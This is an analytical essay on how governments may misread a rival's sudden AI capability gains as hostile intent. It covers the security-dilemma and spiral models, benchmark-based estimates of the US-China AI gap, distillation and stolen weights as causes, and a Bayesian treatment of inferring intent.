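# How sudden AI capability jumps are read as hostile intent, and what can counter that reading

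## The security dilemma and the spiral model

A government watching a rival's weapons or technology has to judge both what the rival can do and what its leaders intend. Analysts can measure capabilities, at least roughly, but they have to infer intentions. When a rival's capabilities improve suddenly and nobody can explain why, a government may infer that the rival's leaders ran a crash programme (a deliberate, concentrated and usually secret state effort) and kept it secret because they meant harm. Scholars of international relations have debated such inferences since the early 1950s, mostly about armies, fleets and missiles. The same problem arises with artificial intelligence because AI systems can improve quickly and for reasons that outsiders cannot see.

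### Countries A and B

In this invented example, the governments of two countries, A and B, distrust each other. In January, A's AI laboratories lead B's by nine months, meaning that B's best model can do about what A's best model could do the previous April. By this April the lead is one month, so B's laboratories have covered eleven months of A's progress in three months. A's analysts had forecast that the gap would hardly change. They now have to explain a capability jump, which is a gain much larger or faster than the observer forecast.

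They look for growth in B's computing power, the obvious cause, and see none. Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it on specialised chips, and more computing power (more chips, or the same chips for longer) usually yields a better model. A big expansion tends to show, because large numbers of chips fill large buildings and draw a lot of electricity.

Unknown to A, B's agents have copied A's model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips to run them can use the model's abilities without having paid for the training. Distillation, by contrast, does not require access to the weights. A developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, for instance on a very large number of its answers, so that the new model acquires some of the other's abilities.

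A's officials can see the jump but not its cause. The simplest explanation is that B has hidden data centres, a secret state programme, and a purpose its leaders want to hide. The officials would be wrong about the data centres, but the theft alone does not show whether they would be right about the purpose. Leaders who feared that a nine-month lead would put their country at A's mercy had a reason to steal the weights, and so did leaders who hoped to gain power over A. Theorists call a state with the first motive security-seeking, because it wants to be safe, and a state with the second expansionist, because it wants to gain at others' expense.

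### Why safety for one alarms another

The security dilemma is that many of the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, whether or not anyone intends it. The theory starts from the premise that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements or protect the weak. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that in domestic life, a person can put bars on the windows or move to a safer street without worrying anyone but criminals. Governments have few precautions that harmless.

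Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, trace the idea to two writers of the early 1950s. John Herz, who coined the term, thought that groups fundamentally face a choice to kill or perish, so fear itself sets them against one another. Herbert Butterfield, a historian, attributed the problem to people's inability to appreciate the fear they arouse in others even when their own intentions are peaceful.

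Booth and Wheeler split the security dilemma into two decisions. A's cabinet must first interpret B's jump as either protection or a bid for advantage, and then choose whether to respond with a show of strength or with reassurance. Misplaced suspicion creates hostility that neither government wanted, while misplaced trust leaves A open to coercion. Once the cabinet settles on "threat", Booth and Wheeler consider its position a strategic challenge rather than a dilemma, even if the interpretation was wrong.

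### The spiral model

Jervis (1976) set out the spiral model in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* to explain how states that want only security come to see each other as hostile and arm in response. Suppose A and B are two such states. The spiral then runs roughly as follows.

1. A's leaders know their own motives. They built up their lead in AI as a precaution.
2. They assume that B's leaders know this too.
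3. B's laboratories close the gap. Since A was (as its leaders see it) no threat to anybody, B had no legitimate reason to hurry, and its leaders must want something that A's lead was preventing.
4. A cuts off B's supply of chips and puts military money into its own laboratories, and its leaders believe that they are answering aggression.
5. B's leaders, equally sure that their own motives are plain to everyone, see a country that was already ahead trying to get further ahead. They draw the same conclusion about A, and act on it.

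The damage in this sequence comes from what Jervis described as two linked failures of empathy, though nobody has lied or wanted a conflict. Leaders do not see that their own arms alarm others, and so they do not see that others may be arming out of alarm. His example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with Senator Tom Connally that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty, and added from the Bible that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." On that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was itself evidence of Soviet guilt. The assumption that Soviet motives were aggressive weakened with time. By the mid-1970s, Jervis reported, 36 per cent of American military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive, whereas less than twenty years earlier officers had divided over whether Moscow sought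 world domination or only further expansion.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout on the 1976 book, explains why leaders don't notice when the policy fails. They think wishfully about their own conduct, attribute its harsher parts to circumstances, and assume the other side understands all this. The other side's anger therefore looks to them like a bluff. If punishment makes the rival angrier, they decide that the punishment was too mild.

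Some spirals involve no mistake. Stephen Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* separates spirals of blunder from spirals of tragedy. American leaders blundered in 1950, when they failed to grasp that China saw a vital interest in keeping their forces away from the Yalu river, on its border with Korea. In a tragedy, a government knows that its measures will frighten its neighbour and takes them anyway, because it sees no other way to be safe. Better information can therefore correct A's reading of B if that reading is a blunder, but it does much less if each government already understands the other's fear and still cannot safely relax. Even if B is peaceful today, it cannot bind its future leaders to stay peaceful, which theorists call a commitment problem.

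### The deterrence model

Jervis contrasted the spiral model with the deterrence model, in which the rival really is expansionist. The rival's leaders take a concession as a sign that pressure works, and they press again. When the conceding government later gives a warning it intends to act on, they may not believe it, and the result can be war.

The two models lead to opposite policies because they predict opposite effects from the same act. Suppose A eases its chip restrictions and proposes talks. If fear drove B's effort, the offer removes some of the reason for it, but if ambition drove it, B's leaders learn that a jump in capability wins concessions. Suppose instead that A threatens sanctions. An ambitious B may back down, while a frightened B will see the threat as confirming its fears. Which option is cautious therefore depends on the sort of rival a government faces.

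History has examples of both too much suspicion and too little. British leaders in the 1930s had learned from the First World War, perhaps too well, that needless suspicion can bring on a catastrophe. They treated Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate. Jervis judged this policy well designed for a Germany that wanted to keep the existing order, but wrote that with the actual Germany it helped destroy Europe.

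The MIT OpenCourseWare handout gives some conditions for choosing between the spiral and deterrence models. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor. Concessions to a strong state are riskier than concessions to a weak one, because a strong state's leaders are more likely to think their threats won the concession. Concessions are also riskier when they give the rival more power to take more, which seems true of chips and access to advanced AI models.

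Most of these conditions presuppose that A knows what B wants, which is what A is trying to find out. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, points out that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, so conduct alone rarely reveals the motive, and historians need the archives. A's officials cannot see B's archives and can only judge probabilities. The distinction between the two motives is also rough. Few states are wholly content, Jervis noted, and some are so insecure that no reasonable assurance would calm them. Conciliating such a state is as fruitless as appeasing an aggressor, even though its motives are defensive.

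### Two conditions and four worlds

Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended largely on two conditions. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own.

The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on the cost of defence relative to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that B spends 100 on forces that could attack, A can restore its safety by spending 60 on defence, B needs 36 to answer that, and so on. The reactions shrink, and total spending levels off at 250. If each side must instead spend 120 to offset every 100, the reactions grow without limit. The severity also depends on timing. Where striking first gives an advantage, a government cannot wait for clear evidence about its rival, because the war may be over before the evidence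 arrives.

How long a government can wait also depends on how large a setback it could survive. Jervis recalled the American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while advocates thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. A's officials, whose margin in AI has just shrunk from nine months to one, could easily divide the same way.

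The other condition is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Fortifications cannot occupy a neighbour's land, so a government that builds only fortifications makes itself safer without threatening anyone, and also reveals something about its aims. Tanks and mobile heavy guns are more ambiguous, and even defences are ambiguous if their owner also has offensive weapons. Booth and Wheeler note that Russian and Chinese planners have long suspected that American missile defences could cover an American first strike.

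Where the distinction holds, a state's intentions can be inferred from its forces. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and rightly asked why it wanted more arms. But Jervis warned that governments often go wrong with this argument because they underestimate how threatening they themselves look. A's officials will want to make a close version of it about B.

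Combining the two conditions gives Jervis's four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous: security-seeking states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first | A milder dilemma: arms still alarm others, but each side can be safe at a tolerable cost |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; a build-up of offensive arms gives warning | Doubly stable: aggressors reveal themselves and have little prospect of success |

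Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, largely because its leaders believed in the power of attack. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. He placed most periods of history in the milder world beside it. Governments can sometimes reach a safer position by agreement. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which left Japan, in a Japanese diplomat's words, with "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense." Nuclear weapons have a similar effect because, although nobody can defend a city against them, an attacker who expects destruction in return gains nothing by going first.

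Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, disputes that the dilemma comes and goes like this. He argues that great powers always face it and almost invariably compete for the means to security, and he does not accept offence-defence theory as a better guide. If he is right, A will compete with B whatever sort of technology AI turns out to be.

### Where general-purpose AI seems to fall

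Offensive and defensive uses of AI seem hard to tell apart. A model that finds software flaws can help an owner repair them or an intruder exploit them, and its weights are the same in both cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), even research meant for protection may speed up attack and shift the balance between the two in ways that are hard to predict. A's analysts could examine every ability of B's new model and still not learn what B wanted it for.

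Whether AI favours attackers or defenders is disputed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives two reasons why it might favour attackers in computer security. An intruder needs only one weakness while a defender has to cover them all, and many organisations neglect even basic precautions, so defensive tools may go unused. In biology, one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that attackers are already ahead and that AI may widen their lead.

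On war between major powers, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that very advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence, and so remove the threat of retaliation on which nuclear peace rests. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, as it did for A. If these doubters are right, nuclear-armed rivals stay in the milder world; otherwise, AI puts them in the doubly dangerous one.

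Governments may have to act before anyone knows who is ahead in AI. Planes and missiles can at least be counted, but tests of AI systems are imprecise and often miss capabilities, so two governments can look at the same models and reach different conclusions. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to use force in a crisis. In 1914, European commanders rushed to mobilise because they wrongly believed that attacking gave an advantage.

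## Establishing that there was a jump and listing what could have caused it

A's officials start with two figures, a nine-month lead in January and a one-month lead in April. They need to know whether the lead shrank before asking why. Analysts estimated both figures from test results and release dates, and other analysts using other tests could have got different ones. In the best-documented real case, the gap between American and Chinese AI models, published estimates in 2026 range from about one month to about eight.

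### How analysts measure the gap

Most estimates begin with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. These might be competition mathematics problems, software faults to repair, or a simulated company network to break into. The crudest way to compare two countries is to subtract one's best score from the other's. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the US and China at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Six months later, in October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reported a record low of around 3 per cent, although Stanford's figure was lower. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported Bloomberg Intelligence's record low of 6 per cent, after a year in which the gap had averaged 10 to 15 per cent.

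Percentages like these are hard to interpret because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. In the spring, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models solved 96 per cent of the problems from one mathematics contest, but on a software test that CAISI keeps private, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro 44 per cent (CAISI, 2026). Depending on the test, an analyst could report near parity or a large American lead.

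CAISI therefore converts scores into time, using a method from the design of school examinations called item response theory. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so that a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI's statisticians find the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole table of results, giving equal weight to five fields (cybersecurity, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics). On the published scale, where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, GPT-5.5 came out at 1,260 and V4 Pro at 800. A task that V4 Pro solves half the time is one that GPT-5.5 solves about 93 per cent of the time. The analysts then look for the date when American models stood where the Chinese model stands now. V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5,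 which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier, so the lag was eight months.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Britain's AI Security Institute looks only at hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (open-weight models are ones whose weights anybody can download). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated two estimates of how far Kimi K3 lags behind the US frontier. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced the model in July 2026. One estimate uses Epoch AI's index and the other uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

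| Chinese models | Basis of comparison | Lag behind leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2023 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI's own suite, partly private | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Results that DeepSeek reported | About 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai (June 2026) | CAISI's overall assessment | About 6 months |
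| GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis index, as scaling01 calculated | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index, as scaling01 calculated | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Whether a gain counts as a capability jump depends on the observer's forecast as much as on the measurement. Someone who had followed Epoch AI's index would have expected a lag of four to fourteen months, and Kimi K3 fell inside that range. Someone following the Artificial Analysis index would have seen the gap nearly vanish. That index gives 58 per cent of its weight to short programming problems and tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed an American model seven months older. scaling01 treats the Artificial Analysis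 index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems fair, and prefers Epoch AI's for general ability.

Estimates from the autumn also seem to conflict. On 20 November two committee chairmen in the American House of Representatives said that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. Their joint report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months before. A week later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both could be right, since the chairmen were describing cybersecurity at that time and Ahmed was forecasting the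 overall gap.

### Jumps that are only apparent

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro two months behind and CAISI's put it eight months behind, so six months of apparent progress depended on who chose the tests. This could happen without cheating. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores, but developers know which public tests will bring them attention and can train for those. As a precaution, CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that no developer could have practised on.

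Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supplied the missing hacking tests a week after the announcement. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that required a working exploit, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 did finish the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so the testers found a real and worrying ability, though one well short of the most capable models of the day.

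A rival can also seem to catch up because the leader is withholding its best models. The analyst scaling01 suspects that much of Kimi K3's apparent success came from American laboratories holding back stronger models while the law on releasing them was unsettled. scaling01 could not prove this from outside, but by September OpenAI had widened the gap again with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index against Kimi K3's 44.

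The same thing can happen in reverse when the rival withholds its work. Suppose B's newest model trails A's by three months on the day B releases it. B's laboratories then publish nothing for six months but stay three months behind A. By then, the published models are nine months apart. When B releases its latest work, the measured lag drops from nine months to three overnight, although no laboratory has made a sudden advance. Secrecy could account for six of the eight months by which A's lead seemed to shrink.

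A's analysts can rule out some of these causes. They can run B's model on problems they have never published, and if the one-month figure holds, B did not simply train for the tests. They can count only what A's laboratories have built, released or not. They cannot find out from outside when B's laboratories finished the model, so a delayed release remains a possible cause.

### Possible causes and the traces they leave

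Most analysts look first at computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. It then examines how anyone with a tenth of the computing power could keep up.

Better algorithms would help a poorer laboratory, but richer ones look for them too and can run more experiments. Copying published ideas is faster than developing them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built their own reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first. But richer laboratories can copy ideas too, so copying does not favour poorer ones by much. Distillation does favour them. Epoch AI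 guesses from patchy evidence that it makes a laboratory's computing power go several times further, which would only partly close a tenfold gap.

An observer finds a complete catch-up suspicious because, on Epoch AI's estimates, the ordinary methods combined would not produce one without a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. B closed almost all of its gap, so something out of the ordinary presumably happened.

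| Possible cause | Traces it leaves | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | Large new buildings, heavy use of electricity, chip orders, smuggling cases | Analysts of satellite images, grid operators, chip makers and customs officers; cloud companies, if the chips are rented |
| A better algorithm | Papers, code, a new design in published weights; other laboratories repeat the result within months | Any competent researcher, if the developer publishes; otherwise only its staff |
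| A crash programme | Budgets, guarded sites, researchers who move to state bodies or stop publishing, and usually the traces of more computing power | Intelligence agencies, former staff, colleagues abroad |
| Distillation | Very large numbers of similar queries to the copied model; answers that resemble its answers | The copied model's developer, from its logs; outsiders see only the resemblance |
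| Stolen weights | Perhaps signs of a break-in at the victim; a model that behaves almost exactly like the victim's | The victim, if it notices, and the thieves |
| Delayed release | Strong models in quick succession; training data that stops oddly early for the release date | The developer, and any government that tests models before release |

Most of these traces are deduced from what each activity requires, because investigators have not catalogued them from past cases. A careful state could hide some of them. Smuggled chips do not appear in any maker's sales to the country, and rented ones may be in a third country. The causes can also occur together, and the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) alleges both smuggling and distillation.

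Of the possible causes, a crash programme implies the most about a government's purposes, and experts dispute whether China has one. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified at a Select Committee hearing in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can do). Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that this may be changing.

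Delayed release, however, can be innocent. Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to test its security controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks make little difference to a lag of several months, but a government could impose a much longer delay without announcing it.

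Companies in the observer's own country employ the people best placed to see evidence of distillation or theft. A's officials might learn more in a week from security staff at A's own laboratories than in a month of studying photographs of B.

### Why stolen weights are the hard case

Stolen research is valuable, Defense One (2026) points out, because it closes technological gaps without the cost and time of development. Outside observers look for that same cost and time. A developer that builds its own model needs chips for the final training run and far more for the experiments beforehand. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, use much more computing power on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI. A thief skips both the experiments and the training run, and may already own enough chips to run the finished model.

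A's officials have seen no growth in B's computing power, so they consider the other possible causes. B's researchers have published nothing that would explain the gain. A's companies check their logs and find no large volume of suspicious queries. If nobody has thought of theft, the only explanation left is a crash programme that B has hidden extremely well.

The mistake is in how the officials treat the missing evidence. A crash programme big enough to gain eight months ought to leave traces, so finding none should make it less likely. Instead they take the lack of traces as a sign of B's skill at concealment, and skilled concealment looks sinister. It is also nearly impossible to refute, because no search covers a whole country. Had theft been on the list, the officials would have noticed that it fits the missing traces better. (How far each observation should shift their estimates is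 a question of probability, which the next section takes up.)

One direct test is for A's laboratories to put the same thousands of questions to B's model and to their own, and look for shared mistakes and peculiar turns of phrase. A close match on things that no two developers would arrive at independently points to copying. But A's laboratories can do this only if B lets outsiders use the model. If B's engineers have kept training the stolen model, the resemblance will fade, and what is left could come from distillation. The laboratories may also be reluctant to look, because a match would show that they had lost their most valuable property without noticing.

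### American reactions to R1 and Kimi K3

The United States has been through a version of this twice in public. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, describes this as the first time a Chinese developer had seemingly innovated ahead of most American companies, because few of them had yet matched OpenAI's reasoning models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that American technology shares lost $1 trillion in value. Commentators asked how DeepSeek had done it, and reports soon followed that OpenAI had evidence of distillation.

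Later that year the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that America's lead was probably closer to three months than the often-cited eighteen, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The committee also thought DeepSeek was highly likely to have used unlawful distillation. Three months would be shorter than any gap in Epoch AI's index since 2023.

Several causes in the table fit R1, and more than one may apply. DeepSeek's researchers had developed their own methods for making training cheaper. They also knew from OpenAI's example that a reasoning model was possible, which helps a lab avoid many false starts. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took about a tenth as much computation as that of OpenAI's first reasoning model, though its figure for OpenAI is speculative. The widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million made R1 look more surprising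 than it was. That figure comes from DeepSeek's report on an earlier model, V3, and Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

Kimi K3 set off a similar reaction in July 2026. Within a day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of about eight months "may have collapsed", and offered distillation and smuggled chips as partial explanations. The British and American hacking tests appeared six days later, so these explanations were published before anyone had established how large the jump was. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), compared Moonshot's claim to have matched the best American models with the test results.

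### The September 2026 advisory

By then the White House had formally accused entities based mostly in China of deliberate, "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models, in a memo issued in April. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar charges against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier in the year, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

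In September the U.S. National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation set out the charge in much more detail in a joint notice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these firms have drawn billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models over millions of exchanges. They accept that distillation is generally a legitimate technique, but allege that the firms broke the American companies' terms of use and made distillation the core of their development strategy rather than a supplement. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

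The best-supported claim is that the querying took place. The agencies list which American models each firm used and often which skills it sought. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which hold the logs, have each reported such activity against their own models, but the public can't check the logs.

Some details in the advisory do not fit together. It states that DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But it dates R1's release to early 2025, and CAISI's figures put GPT-5's release at about August of that year. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. The advisory also states that Moonshot took significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on the market for 37 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which is long enough to use Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training but probably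 not to build the model around them.

It is much less certain that distillation is the core of Chinese progress. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the querying, which show how much the firms wanted the data but are only indirect evidence of how much it helped. Epoch AI estimates that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil a model like R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, so the amounts are large enough to matter. The essay also argues that reasoning ability usually takes a lot of trial-and-error training that a developer must do for itself. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test in which an AI had to find and exploit security flaws that the testers had discovered themselves. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model from which Z.ai had allegedly distilled it, which would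 not be expected from copying alone.

The agencies write that the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them. A government may know that its companies are breaking foreign firms' terms of use and do nothing, for reasons that range from approval to indifference. A month after the advisory, China Daily instead attributed the shrinking gap to a growing group of Chinese developers who were matching DeepSeek's advances.

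The American government is better placed than A's officials because the companies whose models were copied noticed the copying. A hidden crash programme is therefore a less tempting explanation, but there is an opposite risk that people will use one well-supported cause to explain everything. The House chairmen's report in November drew on the agencies' advisory, and its foreword attributes the conduct of the companies that did the copying to the Chinese government: "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap."

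## Weighing what the jump says about intent

Now that A's officials have a list of possible causes, they can return to whether B is expansionist or security-seeking. A capability is evidence of hostile aims only to the extent that an expansionist state was more likely to acquire it than a security-seeking one. If both were equally likely to acquire it, A learns nothing about B's aims from the capability, however much damage it could do.

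Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this exact:

odds after the jump = odds before the jump × (chance of the jump if B is expansionist ÷ chance of the jump if B is security-seeking)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, A's belief should stay the same, and the further it rises above 1, the more suspicious A should become.

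### The arithmetic for A and B

Suppose that before the jump A's officials put the chance that B is expansionist at 30 per cent, or odds of 3 to 7. For simplicity, they consider three ways B could have jumped. An expansionist B would have jumped through a crash programme with probability 0.20, and a security-seeking B with probability 0.05, because such programmes are expensive and an ambitious government has more reason to pay for one. Either kind of B would have jumped by using stolen weights with probability 0.10, and through luck or a better algorithm with probability 0.05.

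| What A's officials take into account | Chance if B is expansionist | Chance if B is security-seeking | Likelihood ratio | Resulting belief that B is expansionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jump, with a crash programme as the only possible cause | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 63% |
| A jump, with all three possible causes | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.75 | 43% |
| Proof of theft, if both kinds of state are equally likely to steal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 30% |
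| Proof of theft, if a security-seeking state is half as likely to steal | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 46% |

B's actions are the same in the first two rows. The 20-point difference between 63 and 43 per cent comes entirely from the causes A's officials failed to consider. When they consider all three causes, theft is the most likely by a small margin (41 per cent, against 39 for a crash programme and 20 for luck), and neither theft nor luck counts against B's motives.

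So most of the error here comes from a missing explanation. Officials who can't name another cause can still allow for one that nobody has thought of. If they gave such a cause a probability of only 0.05 for both kinds of state, their belief in hostile intent would be 52 per cent instead of 63. Distillation and delayed release, which the example leaves out, would lower it further if both kinds of state were equally likely to use them.

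When A's investigators prove the theft, belief falls back to 30 per cent, where it stood before the jump. The proof clears B of the hidden data centres but shows that it broke into A's laboratories. How strongly the theft indicates ambition depends on how much more likely ambitious governments are to steal than governments that only want safety. One could argue that a government that only wanted safety would hesitate to provoke a stronger rival. If that made it half as likely to steal as an ambitious one, belief would settle at 46 per cent. On the same assumption, belief would have been 50 per cent before the proof, so the discovery still helps B slightly. But frightened leaders had about as good a reason to steal as ambitious ones, so a ratio near 1 seems more plausible than a ratio of 2.

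The same test applies to the distillation that American agencies accused six Chinese firms of in September. A company that wants customers has reason to copy a better model whether its government is frightened, ambitious or uninterested, so the copying alone is weak evidence about Beijing's aims. What the government did with the models would be better evidence.

The test also gives figures for the failed search for data centres. Suppose an expansionist B could hide a crash programme three times in ten and a security-seeking B only once in ten, while theft and better algorithms need no new buildings. The failed search then lowers A's belief that B is expansionist from 43 to 37 per cent if officials consider all three causes, but raises it from 63 to 84 per cent if they consider only a crash programme.

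These figures are invented, and a real government would have too few past jumps to estimate such figures well. The direction of each change is more reliable than its size.

### Fear as an explanation

The 0.05 probability that a security-seeking B would launch a crash programme depends on an assumption about how frightened B is. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have explained why that assumption matters.

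Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, separates the question of whether a state is greedy, meaning it wants to expand for reasons other than security, from the question of whether it is insecure. A's officials have treated these as one question. A state can be either, both or neither, and Glaser faults Jervis's spiral and deterrence models for overlooking states that are both. If B is both, A's nine-month lead frightened it, but it would still use an advantage to take something from A, so evidence that fear drove the jump would not show that B was harmless.

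His later article, *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), corrects a step in Jervis's argument. Jervis had observed that governments often cannot infer a rival's motives from its forces and therefore tend to assume the worst. Glaser considers this a logical error, because a government that has learned nothing about a rival's motives has no reason to change its opinion of them. This is the case in the third row of the table, where the ratio is 1 and belief does not change. Assuming the worst can also lead a government to adopt needlessly provocative policies.

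If rational governments don't assume the worst, it is unclear why two security-seeking states would ever grow more suspicious of each other. Glaser, drawing on Kydd, answers that a state need only think it possible that its rival already felt safe. A rival that felt safe would have had no defensive reason to arm, so if the rival arms, the state has to consider greed a more likely motive than before. Jervis had concentrated on the extreme case, in which leaders are certain that their rival knows it has nothing to fear.

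Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, models this formally as an arms race between two states, each either greedy or security-seeking. Each state receives a private, fallible report about the other's type, such as an intelligence service might supply, which leaves it trusting or fearful. Neither state knows the other's motives or what the other believes about its own. In one outcome of the model, trusting security-seekers don't build arms, while fearful security-seekers and greedy states do. Anyone who sees a state building can therefore rule out a trusting security-seeker, and must think greed more likely than before. Suspicion rises even though nobody has made a mistake, and psychological biases can make it rise faster.

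A's calculation can include Kydd's distinction between trusting and fearful states. Suppose that a fearful but security-seeking B would be as likely as an expansionist one to run a crash programme, with probability 0.20, and that a trusting B would never run one. The 0.05 in the table then means A's officials think there was only a one-in-four chance that a peaceful B was afraid of A. That looks low for a country nine months behind a rival it distrusts. If they put the chance at three in four, the 0.05 becomes 0.15, and even officials who consider only a crash programme end up with a 36 per cent probability that B is expansionist, instead of 63 per cent. If they were certain that B knew A to be harmless, the 0.05 would become zero, and a crash programme would prove that B was expansionist. Acheson's remark about NATO in 1949 rested on the same certainty.

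Kydd's model also has a more hopeful outcome, in which even frightened security-seekers hold back to show that they mean no harm. Weak states, and states that would lose a great deal in an arms race or a war, are especially likely to do so. The restraint works as a signal only if it carries some risk, because a greedy state would also make a concession of no military importance.

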